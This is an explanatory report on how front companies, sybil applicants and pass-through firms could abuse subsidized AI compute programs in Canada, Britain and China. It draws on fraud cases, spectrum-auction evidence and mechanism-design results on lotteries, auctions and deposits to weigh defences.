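# Front Companies and False Applicants in Subsidized AI Compute Programs

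## Subsidized compute programs and the three ways to cheat them

A subsidized compute program is a public scheme that gives startups, small firms or researchers computing power for artificial intelligence, or pays part of their bill for it. "Compute" means the specialized chips that train and run AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the data centers that house them. Governments usually limit these programs to applicants of a certain size, place or purpose. A company that does not qualify may get the compute through another company it controls. Eligible companies may also apply several times under different names. Compute programs have a short record, and officials in spectrum auctions and public procurement have dealt with both tricks for decades, so most of the evidence on how to stop them comes from those two fields.

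The case for the subsidy usually starts with the price of chips. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, argue that universities and nonprofits cannot afford large clusters, and that the market will not repay them for what they produce because much of it (scientific knowledge, open software) is free for anyone to use. Ministers tend to justify the subsidy as industrial policy. The Government of Canada (2026) wants "more companies, jobs and intellectual property" to stay in the country.

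What an auditor needs to check depends on which of the two reasons a program has for subsidizing compute. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing program, gives researchers free access, and companies may take part if they commit to publishing their results. Published results are useful to everyone, no matter who controls the applicant. But if a program is meant to help new competitors, an award to a company controlled by an incumbent achieves nothing, so the auditor mainly needs to find out who controls the applicant.

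Demand is high enough to make cheating worthwhile. The British government's Sovereign AI unit backs AI startups with equity and time on public supercomputers. Its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour, so the average request was about 335,000 hours. For comparison, Nagar and Eaves put the whole National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, the main American program, at roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would yield about 44 million GPU-hours in a year of nonstop use. Sovereign AI doubled the supply for startups, though the British figure overstates real need, perhaps by a lot. Applicants lose nothing by asking for more than they need.

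### From application to use

The *Program Guide* from ISED, Canada's federal department for innovation and industry, describes in detail how the C$300 million AI Compute Access Fund works. A company opens an account, verifies its identity and files a short statement of interest, which officials screen for basic eligibility within five business days. Companies that pass may send a full application with a budget, financial accounts and a commercialization plan. ISED then compares the proposals on market potential, capacity, risk and benefit to Canada. A winner signs a contribution agreement, pays a cloud provider for compute and then claims part of the cost back, up to four times a year. The government covers two-thirds of the cost of Canadian compute and, until March 2027, half the cost of foreign compute. The call closed in July 2025. In May 2026 the minister announced the first 44 projects,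 worth C$66 million, or C$1.5 million each on average.

Britain gives time on its own machines instead of money. Chinese cities mostly use vouchers, which cut a company's bill for rented compute. Shanghai's commission for economy and informatization, 上海市经济信息化委 (2025), announced 600 million yuan of them. The city pays up to 30% of the rent, and early-stage and small firms can get up to 100% for as long as a year. Beijing's E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the capital, budgets 100 million yuan a year under 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2025年下半年“算力券”办事指南*. Shenzhen's science and technology innovation bureau, 深圳市科技创新局, normally covers 50% of a contract, or 60% for a company registered less than a year ago. This preference for newcomers depends on the registration date, so an old company could qualify by registering a new one.

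The table compares the rules that matter for a false applicant.

| Program | Who can apply | Most that one applicant can get | Rule on affiliates | Checks on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource, startup route | Startups with substantive AI research in the UK | No figure in the public offer | None in the public offer | Public offer mentions only due diligence on the company |
| Canada, AI Compute Access Fund | For-profit companies registered in Canada, under 500 employees, with revenue or Series A funding | C$3.35 million | No adding up of staff or awards; one application per business number | Paid bills before each reimbursement, annual report, signed or audited accounts |
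| Shanghai compute vouchers | Organizations in the city that develop or apply AI models | 30% of rent; up to 100% for a year for early and small firms | Compute provider must be unaffiliated | Usage logs open to spot checks, audit report, repayment for violations |
| Beijing E-Town vouchers | Organizations operating in the zone | 30% of cost, up to 20 million yuan a year | No control or significant influence between applicant and provider | Provider's stamped usage statement, invoices, bank records, expert review |
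| Shenzhen training vouchers | Companies, universities and research institutes in the city | 50% or 60% of the contract, up to 10 million yuan a year | No investment or ownership tie between applicant and provider | Payment only after the service; provider must be able to log metered use |

The best-known programs serve a wider range of users. NAIRR is open to researchers, educators, students, nonprofits and some small businesses, and has 26 companies and nonprofits as partners. The EU's AI Factories, hubs built around public supercomputers, support startups and established industry as well as academics. India is building a cloud marketplace for researchers, students and entrepreneurs. Nagar and Eaves leave open whether such programs should serve anyone who isn't producing public goods.

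Canada's size limit is less strict than it looks, because the maximum of 500 full-time employees applies to "the recipient", the one corporation that signs. Neither that guide nor ISED's *Application Guide* contains a rule that adds in the staff of a parent or sister company. Nor does either guide apply the cap, which ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund* puts at C$3.35 million, to a corporate group as a whole. A group with three registered subsidiaries has three business numbers and could submit three applications without breaking the published rules. Applicants must list their directors with "relevant affiliations", provide two years of accounts and name the organizations that fund the project, but they do not have to list their shareholders. The requirement that a company have revenue or a Series A round (usually the first large investment from venture capitalists) keeps out empty shells but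 does little to stop a subsidiary whose rich parent can supply either.

ISED's officials run a competition, may look up an applicant online or check its credit, and can reject a proposal they do not believe in. But these protections rely on the officials' discretion, and an official has to notice the connection before acting on it.

The Chinese rules on affiliates, which look tougher, concern ties between the company that rents compute and the company that sells it. If one owner holds both, the two can invent or inflate a bill and collect the subsidy on it. The rules don't stop two sister companies from each claiming a full voucher for compute from an unrelated provider. E-Town's cap adds up all the contracts that one company signs with different providers, but it doesn't include contracts signed by sister companies.

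### Permits, which exist only on paper

A stronger form of rationing would require permits for large amounts of compute and let companies trade them, as power stations trade the right to emit carbon. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a cap on compute for high-stakes training runs, under which developers who show better safeguards would need fewer permits. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose capping the compute companies use to run their models. They expect academics and small firms to gain because they could make money from their efficiency.

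No government is known to run a market in compute permits, with or without a newcomer quota, which is a share of compute or permits reserved for small or new developers. Emissions regulators often hand out permits by "grandfathering", which Bornstein and Bedi write as A = γH, where a company's allowance A is its past emissions H times a factor γ between 0 and 1. A new company has no past emissions, so it gets no allowance and has to buy every permit from the incumbents it hopes to compete with. If a regulator used this method for compute, newcomers would press for a quota, and a quota would give incumbents a reason to look like newcomers.

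### Front entities, sybil applicants and pass-throughs

A **front entity** is an applicant that meets the eligibility rules on paper but is controlled by a party that does not. For example, a developer with 3,000 employees could set up a company with 30, appoint friendly directors and have it apply to a fund for firms with fewer than 500. The scheme needs only one application, and the small company may have a real office and real engineers.

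**Sybil applicants** look independent but share one controller. For example, one founder might register four companies that each request 300,000 GPU-hours. The founder may be eligible for the program, but is cheating by getting four shares when the program meant to give one.

A **pass-through** is an eligible firm that wins an award and hands the work or the resource to an ineligible one. For example, a genuine twelve-person startup might win 200,000 GPU-hours and, for a fee, run a large developer's training jobs on them. The program couldn't detect this by vetting the applicant, however thoroughly, because the startup is what it says it is. It would have to check what runs on the chips.

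The categories overlap. For example, a large developer with three front entities also has three sybil applicants. This overlap does no harm as long as a program checks for each category.

A startup financed by a large cloud company, a common arrangement in AI, is harder to classify. Suppose the startup has 60 employees and has promised to train its models on that company's cloud, and the cloud company owns 30% of the shares, which it paid for partly in cloud credits. Whether the startup is a front entity depends on whether the cloud company has de facto control, the power to run it in practice whoever holds the voting shares. A 30% stake does not settle that. A veto over the budget might amount to de facto control, and so might the ability to cut off the startup's only source of compute. The startup is not a sybil applicant unless the same investor also controls other applicants. It is also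 not a pass-through as long as it runs its own models on the chips, even though the subsidy ends up with the cloud company as payment, because some provider gets paid in every program of this kind.

Suppose the investment contract also gives the cloud company the trained model. The company then gets the product of the subsidized compute without ever receiving or using an award. The definition of a pass-through does not clearly cover this, so a program would have to specify in its rules whether "the resource" includes what is produced with it.

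Existing rules differ on whether this startup could use a subsidy to buy compute from its investor. The 2026 redemption rules of Shenzhen's bureau, 深圳市科技创新局, disqualify any investment tie between voucher holder and provider, so the startup could not spend a voucher with its investor. In E-Town, a 30% holding would probably count as significant influence, which would also rule out the purchase. In Canada, a recipient may not claim its own compute costs if it or one of its subsidiaries is a compute provider, but that wording does not cover a provider that is the recipient's parent or investor. In all three places, the startup could still rent from another provider and collect the subsidy, because the rules restrict whom it buys from but not who controls it.

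### Three harms

The most obvious harm is that the public subsidizes compute for a party it did not mean to help. Where compute is in short supply, a real newcomer also goes without. Repayment covers the public's loss but does less for a startup that missed a year of training.

A front can also defeat a customer check. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, require a provider to identify its customer and the customer's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. In cloud computing, these rules are meant to keep powerful chips away from people who should not have them, such as buyers under sanctions. This harm doesn't depend on a subsidy, because a front that pays full price evades the check just as well, and recovering the money would not undo it. Subsidy programs matter here mainly because a provider might take a government award as proof that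 somebody has already vetted the customer. ISED, for example, screens providers for links to sanctioned countries, but its two guides describe no similar screening of an applicant's owners.

The last harm concerns training-compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. Regulators measure compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the EU's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A developer could try to stay below a threshold by spreading one project over several companies, each of which reports a smaller run. This is compute structuring, which means splitting or disguising computing work to avoid a regulatory threshold. Christoph lists it among the main design problems for a permit market. The threshold fails if nobody adds the runs together, even though every company involved may be eligible, have paid in full and be known to its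 provider.

Nagar and Eaves's figures for NAIRR imply about 7.5 × 10^14 operations a second for each H100. At that speed, by a rough calculation, the average British request of 335,000 GPU-hours comes to about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, one-eleventh of the European threshold. Real training runs achieve well below the rated speed, so a single typical award falls far short of the threshold. A controller could reach it by collecting a few dozen awards, or by adding a few to a large supply of its own.

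### The record of abuse

No publicly known court judgment or audit finding shows that a front company took an award from a public compute program. The related evidence consists of one solid criminal case from the commercial cloud, a fair amount of material on free credits, and concern among some officials in China.

The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* describes the criminal case of Charles O. Parks III. Between January and August 2021, Parks opened numerous accounts with two large cloud providers under a variety of names, email addresses and corporate affiliations, including two of his own companies, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. He persuaded the providers to grant him higher levels of service and deflected their questions about unpaid bills and odd usage. He told one provider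 that he was building a training company for 10,000 students, but he had no students. Parks took more than $3.5 million of computing and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. In August 2025, a federal judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

Parks acted as a sybil applicant, using company names as cover, and his case shows that this method can fool experienced providers for months. It also shows that the theft can be profitable even when the thief recovers little of the compute's value. Parks made less than thirty cents from each dollar of compute he stole, but he still came out well ahead because he had paid nothing for it. However, he stole from companies that bill after use and did not have to get through a competitive application, so the case is weak evidence of how a public program would have fared.

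Startup credits are a closer match, since cloud and AI companies give them to young firms much as governments do. According to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 and Anthropic up to $100,000. Okta describes a service called Ecomagent.in that claims to use such credits to sell cheap AI access, and explains that sellers in this market use bots to register fake accounts and pool what they get. A second service, Poison Claude, advertised that it ran on small sign-up bonuses, such as $100 from Amazon's cloud division, as The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reported. A configuration mistake by its operators revealed nearly 900 active users. That number is firm, but the source of the credits is less certain because the evidence is largely the sellers' own advertisements, and a seller of stolen accounts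 might prefer to talk about bonuses. Okta also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells identity-checking software to stop fake sign-ups.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes the investors and accelerators who refer startups to its credit program responsible for verifying them and for rejecting "unaffiliated, fraudulent, or abusive actors", and it can cut off referrers who fail to do so. In Shanghai, the company that operates the city's AI campus confirms that a tenant qualifies for a subsidy and recommends the rate. The weakness in both programs is that whoever vouches for a startup may also gain from having it as a portfolio company or tenant.

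China has the most vouchers, and people there worry about them most openly. For *害怕被落下就盲目跟风、需求不大也要上?*, 王, 朱 and 陆 (2026), reporters for Outlook, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, interviewed officials in several regions where cities use compute subsidies to lure AI companies from one another. One official said that some companies open a local branch because of the subsidy, and admitted that a city eager for investment finds it hard to judge whether they are real. Another described AI companies that took public money and then folded or vanished, leaving few assets to seize. The reporters name no company and give no sums. They also found a city in the Yangtze delta that could not give away all its vouchers. Where vouchers are left over, a false applicant wastes public money but doesn't prevent others from getting vouchers.

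Shanghai's paperwork suggests that officials there considered pass-throughs specifically. Under the city commission's notice, 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), an applicant pledges that all the rented compute serves its own work and agrees to return the money if inspectors find a violation. The applicant also lists its core researchers and states whether they are current employees who pay tax in the city. A table gives each training job's start and end times to the second, and reviewers can call up the matching log on the spot. The sample table has 128 chips rented for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, of which the company used 88%. The template for the auditor's report has a line for the three largest shareholders, which is more than Canada requires. The log proves that the chips were in use, but it is weaker evidence of whose model they were training.

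Audits have not turned up more so far. The report of Shenzhen's chief auditor, 赖 (2026), *深圳市2025年度本级预算执行和其他财政收支审计工作报告*, has no finding on compute vouchers, but this is little reassurance because it does not list vouchers among the subjects audited. The same auditors did find something very similar to sybil applicants in spending on China's National Games and the matching games for disabled athletes. They flagged eight purchases for signs such as supposedly rival bidders whose agents had their social insurance paid through one company, or suspiciously similar bids. Auditors in other parts of China have found plenty of subsidy abuse. Caixin's *Widespread Abuse Found in China's Consumer Goods Subsidies* (2025) reported millions of yuan in improper claims under a program for household purchases.

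Part of the reason for the silence is that the programs are new. Canada announced its first awards only in May 2026, and Britain's route for startups had been open for about three months by that June. The first Canadian recipients may not yet have had to file an annual report.

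## What an extra identity is worth, and allocation rules that reduce it

With so few cases on record, a program can't estimate cheating from past frauds. It can estimate the temptation, because most of what a dishonest applicant would weigh has a price. Say that a false identity can win a subsidy worth s. Making the identity credible costs c, and the applicant spends that money whatever happens. With probability p the program discovers the fraud, takes the subsidy back and imposes a fine F on top. A cheat who escapes detection gains s − c, and one who doesn't loses F + c. Weighted by the odds, the false identity pays when

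(1 − p)s − pF − c > 0.

Solving for p shows that cheating stops being profitable once the detection rate reaches (s − c)/(s + F). The formula applies to front entities as well as sybil applicants, because an ineligible developer with one front is an applicant whose first identity is false.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the program can collect from a cheat it catches. Nobody can return a used GPU-hour. If officials find the fraud after the chips have run, and the company that signed the agreement has no assets, they recover neither the subsidy nor the fine. The cheat then keeps s − c, whatever the value of p.

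### A program with 50 million GPU-hours to give away

A hypothetical program might reserve 50 million H100-hours a year for newcomers and cap each applicant at 1 million. The quota would keep about 5,700 chips busy all year, slightly more than the NAIRR pilot has, and one full award would keep about 114 busy.

Nvidia rates the faster version of the H100 at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that, a GPU-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP and a full award about 1.4 × 10^24. Seven awards total just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a controller would need eight to pass it. The whole quota is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so nobody could reach 10^26 with subsidized compute alone. With the slower version of the chip that the NAIRR figures imply, a controller would need ten awards to pass 10^25.

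Rental prices give the value of an award. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a transaction index of $2.74 an hour in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53. At the transaction price, a full award of a million hours is worth $2.74 million and the quota $137 million. With Canada's two-thirds reimbursement, the subsidy for the same million hours would be about $1.8 million.

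The price moves quickly. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In September, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that another index had climbed from $2.69 to $3.28 in a month. The measures differ in what they cover, but a fine that looked adequate in late 2025 could easily be too small a year later. CME Group (2026) announced plans for futures contracts on a month's rent of one H100, which would give a program a market forecast to use in setting penalties. Even a good price index can understate s, though, because a developer that cannot find chips at the market price would value an award at more than that price. SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU.

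British demand suggests that a quota of this size would run out. Startups requested 67 million GPU-hours from Sovereign AI in three months, a third more than the imaginary program would supply in a full year. The average request was about a third of the imaginary cap. If the hours were on H100s, it was worth roughly $900,000 at the October price, a large sum for a company that may consist of a registration and a website.

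The remaining numbers are guesses, chosen to show how the formula works. Suppose a convincing small company, with an office and a few engineers, costs $300,000 to set up, the fine is $1 million, and the program catches one false applicant in five. A false identity then earns $1.69 million on average. The program would have to catch 65% of false applicants to make this unprofitable. It would have to catch 52% at SemiAnalysis's October 2025 price and 70% at the September 2026 peak.

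Raising the cost of an identity helps only if the cost is of the same order as the award. If $20,000 of paperwork were enough to pass, the required detection rate would be 73%, not much higher than with the $300,000 company. If passing took $1.5 million of real activity, the rate would fall to 33%. A fee or a new certificate burdens every applicant, so the best requirements are things that an honest startup already has and a controller would have to build from nothing, such as a team that has worked together for a year.

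### Several identities at once

If officials check each application on its own, a controller with n identities expects to earn n times as much as with one. A controller with eight will probably lose at least one, since the chance that all eight survive is only 17%, but still expects to make $13.5 million.

The result changes when one discovery exposes the rest, for instance because officials trace the payments of a company they have caught. The controller then keeps the awards only if every identity survives, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n, and otherwise pays a fine on each. The expected total is

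n[(1 − p)^n (s + F) − F − c].

| False identities | Expected gain if checked separately | Expected gain if one discovery exposes all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.69 million | $1.69 million |
| 2 | $3.38 million | $2.19 million |
| 3 | $5.08 million | $1.84 million |
| 4 | $6.77 million | $0.93 million |
| 5 | $8.46 million | −$0.37 million |
| 8 | $13.54 million | −$5.38 million |

With linked checks, the controller profits most from two false identities and loses money with five, even though officials are no better at spotting any single fake. Using eight, the number needed to pass 10^25 FLOP, would cost the controller $5.4 million on average. Someone might still pay that to avoid the legal duties that apply above the threshold.

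Real programs fall between the two columns. A careful controller would use different lawyers, banks and addresses, which makes links harder to find but also raises c. Linking has no effect on a developer with a single front, as the first row of the table shows.

### What a company register can't tell

The word "sybil" in this sense comes from research on computer networks. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers systems in which strangers connect over a network and no central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party. In such a system, one party can always pass as several, except under conditions too strict to meet in practice. A government program has a central authority, but a company register certifies that a company exists, and two registered companies may have the same owner. Unless some authority also certifies who controls each company, the program is nearly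 as vulnerable to false identities as the systems Douceur considered.

Three of Douceur's results apply well to compute programs. If participants prove they are real by showing a minimum of resources, a party with ρ times that minimum can present ρ identities. A developer with 3,000 engineers could therefore submit 300 applications to a program that accepts any firm with ten. The tests also have to be simultaneous, or one party can use the same resources to pass them one after another. This is a reason to compare all applicants' payrolls on one date instead of visiting their offices over several months, during which the same ten engineers could turn up at each. Finally, if a few accepted participants can vouch for new ones, a party that controls enough accepted participants can add as many identities as it likes. Programs that rely on references from investors, accelerators or earlier winners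 have this weakness.

### Equal shares, lotteries, caps and merit review

A program can also choose an allocation rule that makes a second identity worth less. The simplest rule, equal shares, is about the worst. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) analyzes a reward R split equally among all participating identities. If each identity costs c, a player who uses x identities against y others receives Rx/(x + y) and pays cx. With a reward of 10, a cost of 0.1 per identity and three rival identities, the player nets 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two.

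The rivals can make the same calculation. If all four players keep splitting for as long as it benefits them, each ends up with 18 or 19 identities. Each still gets a quarter of the reward, but together they have spent about 7.5 of the 10 on creating identities. In a public compute program, most of the subsidy's value would be lost to the expense of setting up extra applicants.

An organizer can protect equal shares against splitting by shrinking them as the number of identities grows. If n identities each get a share, a player who adds another gets two shares, each sized for n + 1 identities. For this not to pay, the share has to halve with each added identity, so each of n applicants receives R/2^(n−1). Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that no rule of this type wastes less and still resists splitting whatever an identity costs, even if it is free. With ten applicants, the imaginary program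 would give each about 98,000 hours and leave 98% of its chips idle. No program would adopt this rule, but it shows how much a program would give up if it couldn't check identities and had to rely on the allocation rule alone.

A low per-applicant cap can help when identities have a positive cost, because an award worth less than c isn't worth faking an identity for. A cap by itself only determines how many identities someone needs to take a large total. With the numbers above, splitting stops being profitable when a full award is worth $625,000 or less, which is 228,000 GPU-hours. A controller who wanted to reach 10^25 FLOP would then need more than thirty awards. But 228,000 hours is also well below what the average British applicant asked for. The program would also have over 200 recipients to monitor instead of 50, and p would fall if its staff did not grow to match.

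Lotteries are often seen as the fair alternative, but they also reward extra tickets. Suppose 200 applicants compete for the 50 full awards. One ticket has a one in four chance of winning, and a second nearly doubles the controller's expected winnings. But if applicants have to meet every requirement before the draw, a lottery divides the expected value of the prize by four without lowering the cost of preparing an identity. The expected gain from a false ticket then falls from $1.69 million to about $200,000, and somewhat stricter eligibility rules would eliminate it. If a controller can instead enter with $20,000 of paperwork and hire the engineers only after winning, the expected gain doubles to about $400,000. A program that runs a lottery should therefore test eligibility as of the application date, even if it saves effort by inspecting only the winners.

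Under merit review, which Canada uses, a second identity needs a second project that looks worth funding. Copies of one proposal compete with each other, and a reviewer who reads both may notice. This protection has probably weakened now that language models can write any number of plausible research plans. Merit review may even favor a front entity over a real newcomer, because the large developer behind the front can supply better engineers, stronger preliminary results and a more convincing budget.

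Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that a controller can also gain by splitting under rules that treat its total bid or stake the same however the controller divides it, if it can commit its identities to act as independent competitors. In a standard model where two firms choose how much to produce, with a simple linear demand curve and no costs, each firm earns 1/9. If one splits into two firms that really do compete, each of the three earns 1/16, so the owner of two earns 1/8, more than the original 1/9. A corporate group whose subsidiaries have their own managers and budgets is in a similar position. Evidence that two applicants behave as rivals therefore doesn't show that they have different owners.

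### Auctions

Another approach is to charge for the award through an auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who also bids under a false name can't lower the price, and may raise it if the false bid comes second. An allocation rule is false-name-proof if no bidder can ever do better than by bidding honestly under one name. The second-price auction is false-name-proof when there is a single item for sale.

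Auctions that sell several items at once can reward bidding under false names. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price idea to bundles. Each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. In a version of the paper's example adapted to compute, a program sells two blocks of time on one cluster. Company A values each block at $7 million and the pair at $14 million. Company B has a large training run that needs both blocks, so it values the pair at $12 million and a single block at nothing.

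If A bids under its own name, it wins both blocks and pays $12 million, which is what they would have been worth to B. If A instead bids as two companies, each wanting one block at $7 million, both companies win and the auctioneer charges each separately. Without the first company, B would get both blocks, so the other bidders would receive $12 million of value. With it, they receive $7 million, the value of one block to the second company. The first company therefore pays the $5 million difference, and so does the second. A gets the same two blocks for $10 million.

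Splitting can also send the compute to a bidder who values it less. If A valued the blocks at only $5.5 million each, B's $12 million bid should win. But A could bid $7 million under each of its two names, pay $10 million in total and gain $1 million. Yokoo and colleagues prove that when bidders may want bundles, no auction, VCG or otherwise, can both be false-name-proof and always give the goods to those who value them most.

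They also show that VCG is false-name-proof if every bidder values each additional unit no more than the last. Small jobs on rented chips nearly meet this condition, but a large training run doesn't, since half a cluster may be useless to it. In the example, the cheat's own values were ordinary, and the cheating was possible because an honest rival needed all the units or none. A program can reduce the risk by selling uniform awards that are each useful on their own.

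Splitting is also risky for a bidder who does not know what the others will bid. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives one case in which false names help the bidder who uses them and another in which they hurt that bidder. This risk may discourage a cautious bidder, but a controller that has taken part in several rounds will have a fair idea of what its rivals pay.

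When there is a single item to award, no lottery that gives a lower bidder a chance of winning can meet a strict standard of safety against false identities. In *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) prove that only the second-price auction, with ties broken evenly, meets all five of their conditions: it always awards the item, treats bidders alike, charges nothing to those who value the item at nothing, makes honest bidding the best policy, and never rewards a false identity.

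The main step of the proof considers one bidder who values the item at u and n − 1 rivals who value it at a lower amount v. Let x be the chance that the high bidder wins. If that bidder adds a false identity that bids v, the false identity brings an extra (1 − x)/n chance of winning, at a profit of at least u − v. To remove the incentive to do this, the rule must give the bidder at least that much more for bidding without the false identity. The same holds for each additional rival, so the required advantages add up to (u − v) times the sum of the terms (1 − x)/n. The series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, but no bidder can gain more than u. So x must come arbitrarily close to 1 when the field is large, which rules out a lottery. Pan and colleagues then show that the high bidder must win in small fields too.

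This result is strong, but its assumptions are narrow. Other rules become possible when there are several identical items and each bidder wants only one. For example, the organizer can sometimes give m items to a random m of the top m + 1 bidders. This is little help to a compute program, because the controller it needs to stop wants many awards. Other rules are also possible under a weaker test, which requires only that a false identity be unprofitable on average when everybody else bids honestly under one name. Pan and colleagues construct a rule that meets this standard. When at least two bids reach a set level, the organizer draws lots among those bidders and charges the winner that level. Otherwise, the organizer runs a second-price auction. The level rises with the number of bids, so each false identity raises the price that the winner of a draw pays. If ten bidders' values are spread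 evenly between 0 and 1, the level is 0.9, so only very high bidders can enter a draw, and one takes place about 26% of the time.

Pan and colleagues leave open what is possible when identities are cheap but not free, as they are in any program that checks its applicants, so their theorem doesn't prove that a newcomer quota must fail. It does mean that a program that wants to favor anyone other than the highest bidder can't rely on its allocation rule alone and has to spend money on verifying applicants' identities.

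Allocation is much easier when administrators already know who the applicants are. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme et al., 2026) describes an internal market that Google uses to distribute several hundred thousand AI chips for training. Administrators give each team credits according to its importance to the business, software bids on the team's behalf, and prices adjust about once a minute. A team can't get more credits by calling itself two teams, because the administrators know who works for whom. A government could copy the market and give every approved newcomer the same number of credits, which would help chips move to where they are most useful. But an applicant with two approved identities would get twice the credits, so the market wouldn't reduce the value of a second identity.

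### Deposits

A deposit gives the program something to seize. If a front company has no assets and officials discover the fraud only after the company has used the compute, they will collect only the deposit D. The cheat's payoff is s − c − pD. In the running example, a cheat who is certain to be caught would still gain $1.44 million after losing a $1 million deposit. To deter fraud, the deposit would have to approach the value of the award, unless the program releases the hours in installments and stops when it finds a problem.

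A deposit costs honest newcomers money even if it is fully refunded. Suppose a program holds $500,000 from each recipient for a year. This costs a startup whose investors expect a 20% return $100,000, while it costs a large developer that borrows at 5% $25,000. A startup with $400,000 in the bank can't apply. The deposit therefore favors applicants with plenty of cash, including fronts with rich parent companies.

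*Reversing Reserve Logic* (Odahara, 2026) looks for the best rule when honest applicants are short of cash and the operator can't tell who controls which account. The model has one slot, a number of honest users and one possible intruder who can open any number of accounts. The honest users all value the slot equally, and more than the intruder does, but each has a private limit on the deposit it can post. The intruder can post any amount up to a ceiling. Everyone posts without seeing the others' deposits. The operator may consider only an applicant's own deposit and the highest rival deposit. It may give the slot only to the top depositor, and if it turns that applicant down, it doesn't offer the slot to anyone else. It aims to do as well as possible for honest users while giving the intruder no reason to enter.

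Oddly, the operator in Odahara's solution sometimes refuses the leader because the runner-up's deposit is too high. A high runner-up deposit is more likely when the leader is an intruder. With two honest users, an honest leader has beaten one honest rival, while a leading intruder has beaten two, and the higher of two deposits tends to be larger than a single one. If deposit limits are spread evenly up to the ceiling, a runner-up deposit at 90% of the ceiling is 1.8 times as likely when the leader is an intruder as when it is an honest user who posted the same amount. A runner-up deposit at 20% is only 0.4 times as likely.

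In a case with the same proportions as Odahara's main example, two honest startups compete for a slot worth $1.5 million to a startup and $950,000 to an intruder, and deposits are capped at $1 million. Under the best rule, the outcome for a leader who has posted the full $1 million depends on the runner-up's deposit. If the runner-up posted less than about $545,000, the leader gets the slot and the deposit back. Between $545,000 and $860,000, the leader gets the slot but loses the deposit. Above $860,000, the leader loses the deposit and the slot stays empty. An intruder who posts $1 million would win 74% of the time, which is worth $703,000, and would forfeit the deposit 70% of the time, which costs the same amount, so the intruder's expected gain is zero.

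The operator leaves the slot empty only 2.9% of the time. In return, it can refund more deposits in quieter rounds, and honest startups end up 4.7% better off than under the best rule that always gives the slot to the leader. The operator would never need to withhold the slot if the intruder valued it at $750,000 or less, but withholding would be the only way to keep out an intruder who valued it above the $1 million ceiling.

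Odahara's formulas also give the burden on startups with different amounts of cash. A losing applicant can also forfeit its deposit if the highest rival deposit is large enough.

| Deposit the startup can afford | Chance of getting the slot | Chance of losing the deposit | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 20% | 10% | $280,000 |
| $500,000 | 50% | 28% | $612,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 86% | 46% | $835,000 |

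All three startups would make equally good use of the slot, but the poorest can expect a third of what the richest gets. Even in rounds with no intruder, the two honest applicants together forfeit an average of $369,000 per slot, about a quarter of what the slot is worth. That is a high cost for a program meant to help newcomers, though a finance ministry might not mind, since it keeps the money. It would also be hard to justify to a startup that lost $1 million and the slot because somebody else's deposit was high.

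Several of the assumptions fit public compute badly. The model assumes that the intruder values a GPU-hour less than honest users do, but a large developer may well value it more than a startup does. Odahara shows that an intruder who wants one slot gains nothing by opening several accounts, as long as the honest users behave as expected, and says that this falls short of general false-name-proofness. The model doesn't cover controllers who want eight slots or those who can wait to see what others post. The intruder is also merely indifferent about entering, though any small cost of opening an account would be enough to keep them out. The benefit of withholding also shrinks fast as the number of participants grows. In Odahara's calculations with ten honest users, it never exceeded 0.004%, and Britain's program drew far more than ten applicants. The idea is more useful for a small, repeated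 allocation, such as a nightly slot on a shared cluster, than for an annual quota.

An operator that knew exactly how many honest applicants to expect could do much better by refunding every deposit when the count was right, and seizing every deposit and awarding nothing when there was an extra applicant. Odahara proves that this plan can fail if the operator is unsure whether to expect, say, two applicants or three, and no operator of an open program knows the number in advance.

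Odahara's comparison with an ordinary second-price auction is perhaps more informative about a newcomer quota than the new rule is. The same intruder bids $950,000 against the same two startups, which each bid as much as they can afford. The intruder wins 90% of the time, although the slot is worth more than 1.5 times as much to either startup as to the intruder. The startups lose because they lack cash, not because of false names. This is the usual argument for giving small bidders a discount or reserving lots for them.

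## Choosing between reserved lots, discounts and caps: evidence from spectrum auctions

A discount would help the two startups in Odahara's auction. If they pay only 75% of what they bid, a startup with $750,000 in cash can bid $1 million, and the intruder's $950,000 bid wins 51% of the time instead of 90%. But if the intruder gets the same discount through a front entity, it can bid up to $1.27 million and wins 90% of the time, the same as with no discount.

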